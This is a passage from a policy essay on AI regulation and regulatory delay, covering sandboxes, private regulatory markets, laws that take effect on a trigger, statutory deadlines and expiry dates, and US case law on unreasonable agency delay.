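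Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies in the British sandbox raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable companies outside it. This suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, but it doesn't show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules afterwards.

Utah is testing medical AI under supervision. The state already let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and that oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, and so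 can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample.

This design requires little of the state's own staff, because a physician can judge an acne prescription without knowing how the AI works. But the number of patients limits what the reviews can detect. The table shows the chance of at least one serious error among the patients reviewed, assuming errors are independent.

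| True rate of serious errors | Chance of one in the first 100 patients | Chance of one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first 500 reviews will almost certainly include an error that affects one patient in 100, but probably won't include an error that affects one in 1,000. If the weekly sample then covers 20 patients, the physician will see the rarer error about once a year. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but for a drug that can kill, Utah would need many more reviews before loosening its supervision.

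A count of patients is also a weak reason to loosen oversight unless the results are good. The state needs to know how often doctors make the same mistakes. The count should start again if the company replaces the model, because reviews of the old model are poor evidence about the new one.

Each sandbox trial also takes supervisors' time, so a regulator with a small staff can run only a few. Sandboxes best suit products whose harm stays with the people in the trial. An AI model is a poor fit once its developer has published the weights, because no regulator can then limit it to 500 users.

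### Paying private regulators

Instead of trying to match companies' expertise itself, a government could create a market for it. Hadfield and Clark call this a regulatory market. For hiring software, it might work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a limit on unjustified differences between the selection rates of men and women.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve that outcome. One might audit the data used to train the software, while another tests the software's decisions.
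3. Every company that sells hiring software must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises those that break the requirements.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

The private regulators should compete on cost and convenience, because all of them must meet the government's standard. A company that invents a cheaper way to detect discrimination can win customers, which gives investors a reason to pay for the research. A private regulator could also get licences in several countries, so a developer would deal with one set of checks while each government kept its own targets.

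Ball based his proposal for private governance partly on this idea, but made it voluntary and limited it mainly to frontier developers. A government commission would license private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit each participating developer every year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for damages when someone else misused its model to cause harm, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, all of that body's clients would lose this protection, so a careful developer would have reason to avoid a lax body.

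Ball compares AI to the telephone, noting that fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. But a developer can train a model to refuse a fraudster's request, and a phone company can't do that with its lines. His plan would also leave some victims to bear the loss when a certified developer had been careless. It would leave the public better off only if the audits prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits does.

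State legislators have adopted parts of these ideas. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that an earlier version of California's SB 813, which offered participating companies some protection from liability, stalled that year. Governor Newsom signed a very different version in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations". Companies don't have to hire one, and hiring one doesn't give them immunity. A court may treat an audit that followed the law's standards as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.

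| Scheme | Must a company use a private checker? | Main reason to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Yes | Penalties for companies that don't |
| Ball's proposal | No | Protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| California's SB 813 | No | An audit may help in court |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 | Legal duty |

California has so far dropped both incentives that the two proposals rely on. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), so California may end up with qualified auditors but few customers. Illinois has required audits, though no one has yet shown that there will be enough good auditors to do them.

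Other legislators are considering the idea. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification and where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, reports that Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April. The group also says that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke their licences. No government has yet run a full regulatory market for AI, so the evidence has to come from other industries.

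### Who supervises the private regulators?

Hadfield argues that governments would find it easier to oversee private regulators than to regulate AI companies directly, in reply to the objection that a government unable to do one may be unable to do the other. Officials can judge whether accidents have fallen without knowing how to build a safer car. They would also have perhaps five or ten private regulators to watch instead of 1,000 companies. They could require these regulators to provide data as a condition of their licences, and competitors would have a reason to report a rival that cheated.

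The closest existing example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve those rules and oversees the authority's operations. The arrangement shows that a public agency can supervise a private regulator, but the authority has no competitors, and the commission already knows a great deal about finance.

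Hadfield and Clark also discuss two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to investments that turned out to be very risky. No public body formally supervised the agencies, and the law shielded them from liability for such errors. In aviation, the FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft. Inspectors repeatedly warned that the FAA's oversight was inadequate before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. An independent private regulator might have done better than Boeing's own employees, but in both cases the government delegated the technical work and then neglected to supervise it.

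The EU's experience with the AI Act also supports the objection. Licensing private experts takes public capacity too, and many member states were late in naming the authorities that approve private assessment bodies.

Hadfield's reply is strongest when harm is frequent and easy to count. With self-driving cars, a government can compare accident rates among the clients of different private regulators and act within a year or two. It can't do this with biological weapons, because waiting for an attack would defeat the purpose. Hadfield and Clark propose that an expert group decide whether each private regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model doesn't increase the danger. The government would need fewer experts to judge these tests than to test every model itself, but they would have to be just as skilled.

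Frontier AI is also a difficult market for private regulators because it has few developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. A private regulator with two clients can't afford to lose either, so it may be lenient with both. Under Ball's proposal, the threat of every client losing protection might make developers more careful, but it could also make the commission reluctant to act. If one private body certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

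California's law leaves its agency with the same problem. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that the bill required no minimum experience of verifiers and no independent validation of their methods. The alliance had an interest in finding faults, because it opposed the whole scheme and prefers that companies assess themselves. But the final law does leave the agency to decide what counts as "sufficient technical expertise", which is difficult for an agency with little of its own.

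Private regulators are therefore most useful to a government that can measure results but lacks the staff to inspect every company. They are a poor substitute for expertise that the government lacks altogether.

### What if the regulator prefers to wait?

All these remedies depend on the regulator wanting to act. If it doesn't, it can accept the new staff or powers and keep waiting.

| Remedy | How a reluctant regulator can still delay | A sign that this is happening |
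|---|---|---|
| More experts | Give them studies with no end date | Staff numbers rise, but no proposals follow |
| Updatable details | Leave an outdated figure in place | Its own experts recommend a change and it does nothing |
| Soft law | Treat guidance as a reason not to write a rule | The same draft is still in use years later |
| Sandboxes | Keep extending the trials | Trials produce results but no decision |
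| Private regulators | Delay the licensing criteria or set easy targets | No licences, or none ever revoked despite poor results |

The FDA's draft software policy, which never became a rule, shows how this can happen with soft law. A faster procedure would not have stopped the agency from postponing its e-cigarette deadline in 2017.

A legislature can reduce the regulator's discretion by placing a duty directly on companies, as Illinois did with its audits. It can also limit the regulator's freedom to wait by fixing dates and conditions in advance. But a deadlocked legislature may be unable to adopt any of these measures, leaving the agency with guidance and whatever hiring its budget allows.

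Wrongly blaming regulatory lag on incapacity can waste years, because recruiting experts or licensing private regulators may take that long. But giving regulators the capacity they lack is also a good way to test whether incapacity is the cause. For example, Congress could give the Federal Election Commission a quorum, more staff and clear power over political deepfakes. If the commission then wrote a rule, incapacity would have been a large part of the problem. If its members still declined, incapacity could not be the main explanation.

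## What oversight suits regulators who choose to wait?

A regulator that is able to write a rule now may still have a good reason to wait. It should then use the delay to learn and eventually make a decision. Extra staff help it learn but do much less to ensure that it decides.

### Preparing now, regulating later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, set out a strategy for this kind of waiting in April 2026. Their essay, *Radical Optionality*, starts from four assumptions:

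1. There is a real possibility that "transformative AI", which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such large effects and with military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

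Someone who accepted only the first three could simply wait for the technology to arrive. Winter and Bullock also accept the fourth, so they want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the information, legal authority and staff to regulate well later. The plan is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They would fund a measure with a 95% chance of wasting the money and a 5% chance of helping, and they worry only about harm to innovation.

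Under their plan, developers would report safety tests and security measures to a federal agency and publish the less sensitive information. They estimate that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Auditors would later check what the companies reported. The plan would also legally protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law. California's SB 53 protects only some employees, such as those responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks.

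Winter and Bullock also want Congress to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into statute and fund it properly. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gets roughly ten times as much money. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and security standards that companies must meet to win federal contracts.

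One proposal is to let agencies define which models a law covers, because statutes are slow to amend. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost under $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the model would probably still have fallen below the bill's threshold.

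The federal government has adopted a little of this in its June 2026 order on voluntary reviews of new models. The Federation of American Scientists calls the order "a textbook example of soft law". Officials may learn a good deal from companies that take part, but the order gives them no power to act on what they learn.

### Would anyone use the option?

The plan is convenient for AI companies, which would get the restraint immediately while the public got a promise. Bullock (2026) replies that companies would benefit from a capable regulator too, because if the public suddenly demanded rules, they might prefer a government that could write narrow, competent ones. Winter and Bullock argue that a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want strict rules now should support reporting and hiring while they campaign for more. But legislators who have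 passed a reporting law may feel that they have dealt with AI, and a company can praise the restraint while lobbying against everything else in the plan.

It is also unclear whether politicians would use the capacity they had built. *Radical Optionality* suggests that a strong response could become "politically inevitable" once dire risks appear, and that an unprepared government would then act badly. Online privacy is a discouraging precedent, since Congress still had no general privacy law 25 years after the FTC told it that self-regulation had fallen short. A disaster might move Congress more than the FTC's report did, but *Radical Optionality* also notes that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock use this figure to argue against blocking state laws too early, but it applies equally to any future law that would put this capacity to use.

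Libertarians fear the opposite, that regulators will use new powers too soon. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies and that the proposed measures "aren't weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse". They left wider emergency powers out of the plan partly because the Department of War appeared to be abusing such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Leaving them out should reassure libertarians, but an agency might then need a new statute before it could stop a dangerous release.

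In the option-value model, q is the chance that waiting leads to a well-informed decision. In the worked example, waiting was better than acting immediately only if q was above 0.5. Suppose useful evidence arrives in time with probability 0.9, and the regulator has the skill to act on it with probability 0.6 and the power and political support to do so with probability 0.5. If these are independent, q is 0.27. Hiring enough experts to raise the 0.6 to 0.9 lifts q only to about 0.41. If the legislature also granted the power in advance, raising the 0.5 to 0.8, q would be about 0.65.

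Even a regulator with staff, power and support has to know when to act. Bullock concedes he cannot promise "that everyone will agree" on when AI has become advanced enough to require regulation. A reader commenting on his article at AI Frontiers gives the example of software that ranks a résumé 47th when it should have been 12th. Nobody sues over one such error, and even a million of them may never look like an emergency.

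### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a rule now that takes effect only when a trigger is met. Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes many such rules in *Adaptive AI Laws*. One set of laws might raise unemployment benefits if AI destroys jobs, and another might improve sick leave if employment grows. Some duties could also increase gradually as models become more capable. Companies would know the rules in advance, and legislators would not have to guess which conditions will arise.

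Several developers have already made voluntary pledges of this kind, promising particular safeguards if a model shows a particular ability. Skladany considers them insufficient because they carry no penalties, don't cover every developer and let the company decide what is safe enough. The wording also matters, because a pledge can define a threshold without committing the company to act when a model crosses it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, classifies promises about what result counts as crossing a threshold separately from promises about what the company must then do.

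Suppose a state's legislators disagree about whether to require yearly independent audits of software that ranks job applicants, but agree that audits would be justified if discrimination were common. They could pass the following law.

| Element | Draft provision |
|---|---|
| Measure | Each year the civil rights agency picks 40 products at random and tests each on pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex |
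| Threshold | Five or more products rank women lower by more than a stated margin |
| Body that decides | A panel of statisticians with fixed terms certifies by 1 March whether the threshold has been met |
| Effect | If it has, every vendor must have its product audited each year, starting on 1 July |
| Default | If the panel has not decided by 1 March, the duty starts on 1 July anyway |

Under this law, a state would not need to rely on complaints, because testing would check for the small, scattered harms that rejected applicants can't see. If a reluctant agency skipped the tests, the audits would begin by default because the panel would have nothing to certify.

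Vendors could still game the law. Their software might detect paired CVs and treat them equally, so the agency would have to keep its test CVs secret and change them every year. A vendor could also register many harmless versions of its product to dilute the sample, unless the agency picked products in proportion to the number of applicants they rank. People who want audits could also exploit the default, by tying up the panel in lawsuits until after 1 March.

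The trigger could also give the wrong result by chance. If the state can tolerate 5% of products failing the test but not 15%, it faces two possible errors. When the true share is 5%, at least five of the 40 will fail in about one year in 20, so the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 39%. When the true share is 15%, the trigger will miss the problem in about one year in four. A larger sample could reduce both errors but would cost more. The test might also measure the wrong thing, since software that treats paired CVs equally may still mark down people with career breaks, most of whom may be women. As Bommasani and colleagues put it, a useful threshold is a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what people can measure.

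A trigger for catastrophic risks has to be based on what a model can do in tests, not on harm that has already happened. An article in Transformer points out that if legislators start work only after a model meets such a trigger, and then need 24 months, they may be too late. But it also calls writing particular triggers into law premature, because researchers don't yet know which abilities to look for, how to test for them or what safeguards would work. The hiring example avoids part of this problem because its drafters know what discrimination in hiring looks like. For newer risks, a legislature could set the duty and the default in the statute and let an agency revise the tests.

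O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose a trigger based on cost. They generally disagree with each other about how much to regulate AI, but both expect AI to take over much of the compliance work, such as running evaluations and compiling reports. A rule with an "automatability trigger" would take effect only once AI tools could do most of that work or compliance cost less than a set amount. Small companies would then be at less of a disadvantage, and the rule would take effect sooner if AI progressed faster.

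But a cost trigger does not depend on how dangerous a model is, so the rule would not apply if a model became dangerous while compliance was still expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier also accept that regulation can remain costly after much of the paperwork is automated, for instance if a company has to redesign its product. And AI companies would be well placed to delay the tools that trigger the companies' own duties, as they could have delayed the standards under the Commission's first plan for the EU's high-risk rules.

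### Making a regulator decide

A less ambitious approach is to make a regulator publish its reasons for waiting. The US Endangered Species Act does this for petitions to protect a species. If the Fish and Wildlife Service finds that protection is justified but that other species must come first, it has to publish that finding with its reasons and reconsider the petition every year. A court can review the finding. The public can see which species are waiting and why, but the service can give much the same reasons each year. In 2011, with about 250 species waiting, the service settled lawsuits by promising to decide on all of them by 2016.

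A fixed review date is easier for outsiders to enforce, though they may have to sue. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set a standard for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged for three decades. Because missing the review date was a clear breach, campaigners in Missouri could take the agency to court. The court ordered a review, and in 2008 the EPA made the standard ten times stricter.

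Congress can also attach a consequence to a missed deadline, which American lawyers call a "hammer". In 1984 Congress told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages. Any listed waste that still had no standard in May 1990 would be banned from landfill. Companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay now needed the rule, and the EPA finished the last group of standards that month. A hammer works best if the consequence is uncomfortable for those who would normally benefit from delay, but not so harsh that legislators cancel it.

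An expiry date applies the same pressure to the legislature. Adler and Walker (2019), in *Delegation and Time*, argue that Congress should regularly renew the statutes that give agencies their powers. Otherwise, agencies stretch old laws to cover problems that the original legislators never considered, as the EPA did with greenhouse gases. William Douglas, later a Supreme Court justice, advised President Roosevelt to give new agencies a limited life because they would do their creative work within a decade and then stagnate. Colorado adopted a law of this kind in 1976, and within five years 36 states had one. However, a review sometimes cost as much as the state saved by closing unnecessary programmes.

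Expiry dates have had mixed results. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave the government wide surveillance powers, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire in 2005. The deadline led to debate and numerous reforms, but Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. In 2011 it extended the remaining powers by changing only the date. In 2015 it let them lapse for a day and then passed substantial changes to surveillance law.

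Other expiry dates had almost no effect. In 2019, Congress's budget office found nearly 1,000 expired authorisations for spending. The authorisation for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator, ran out in 2013, but Congress kept funding the agency. In the early 1990s, legislators shelved bills to renew and reform environmental laws because nothing happened when the old authorisations expired. Adler and Walker therefore suggest that a failure to renew should, by default, hurt several groups without causing a disaster. For example, an agency might keep enforcing its existing rules but be unable to issue new rules or permits. Something similar happened when the Export-Import Bank's authority lapsed in 2015. The bank could serve existing customers but not take on new ones, and within months Congress had renewed its authority with reforms.

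They also answer the objection that expiry dates favour deregulation. In the states, laws that set expiry dates have done more to encourage oversight than to abolish rules, and Congress has often made environmental statutes stricter when renewing them. But that evidence comes from legislatures that could still agree on new laws. In a deadlocked legislature, those who want a rule to expire need only do nothing. If an AI rule expires and the legislature has only a 30% chance of passing a replacement, the rule will probably disappear even if it has worked.

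The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours "strategic forbearance" on AI, wants future AI rules to include expiry dates and compulsory reviews. A legislature could put an expiry date on forbearance too. If the ten-year ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 had been written to expire after two years unless Congress passed a federal rule, those who wanted to keep waiting would have needed enough votes in Congress to extend it.

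### Why courts seldom order a rule

In the United States, people who think an agency has waited too long can sue. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but judges rarely order an agency to act faster.

The leading case on unreasonable delay is *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. Consumer groups complained that the FCC had spent years without deciding whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers money. The federal appeals court in Washington listed six considerations, which courts still use:

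1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable in the statute may show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider whether hurrying one task would hold up more important ones.
5. It should consider who suffers from the delay, and how much.
6. It can find a delay unreasonable even if the agency has done nothing improper.

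The fourth consideration often decides the case, because an agency short of staff can nearly always point to other urgent work. Even in *TRAC*, the court kept the case open and required the FCC to report on its progress, but didn't order it to decide. Courts sometimes go further. In 2002 an appeals court found that OSHA had waited too long to protect workers from hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. Campaigners had petitioned for a standard in 1993, and OSHA issued one in 2006, more than three years after the ruling.

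A lawsuit is harder still if no statute requires a specific step. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists argued that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and the bureau's general duty to preserve the land let it choose how to do so. Even when an agency has a legal deadline, a court can usually order it to make a decision but not dictate the outcome.

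People can get around part of this problem by petitioning for a rule, because a court can review an agency's refusal. The petitioners in *Massachusetts v. EPA* did this. The Supreme Court required the EPA to ground its reasons for refusing in the statute, but described review of such refusals as "extremely limited" and "highly deferential". The EPA issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010, more than ten years after the petition.

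Judges show this caution because they don't know what else an agency's staff could be doing, and because if they ordered agencies to issue every late rule, the agencies with the most determined opponents in court would lose control of their priorities. They are more willing to strike down a postponement, as in the e-cigarette case, because the agency has then changed an existing date. A legislature that wants courts to police agencies that wait on AI should therefore name the rule it wants and its due date. Such deadlines also tend to speed up agencies without a lawsuit.

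### Measures that help under either diagnosis

A legislature often has to act before it knows whether a regulator is unable to keep up or is choosing to wait. Incident reporting is useful in both cases. A regulator that can't keep up gets information it could not have collected itself, and one that is waiting to learn gets evidence it can use to decide. If the reports show a growing problem and the regulator still does nothing, it will be harder for it to claim that it needs more evidence.

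The details of reporting rules affect how much anyone learns from the reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York sets a single deadline for reports, while California and the EU's code of practice set different deadlines according to severity. A short deadline helps officials respond to an emergency, but a company may not yet know the cause, so it should have to follow up with a fuller report. A regulator with few staff may leave reports unread. If companies have to publish the less sensitive parts, academics and journalists can do some of the reading.

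Whistleblower protection is also useful, and it requires little work from the regulator until someone comes forward. A duty to tell people when AI has affected a decision about them is useful too. Colorado's replacement AI law is built around disclosure, and Byte Back (2026) reports that draft rules under it set out what companies must tell people after an unfavourable decision. A rejected applicant who learns that software ranked the applications at least knows to ask about it.

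A hammer, a consequence that takes effect automatically if the regulator doesn't decide in time, by contrast helps only if the regulator can act. It gives a capable agency that is putting off a decision, and the companies affected, a reason to finish. But if the agency lacks experts or standards, the default takes effect with nobody ready to apply it. The EU faced that prospect with its high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, and legislators postponed them.
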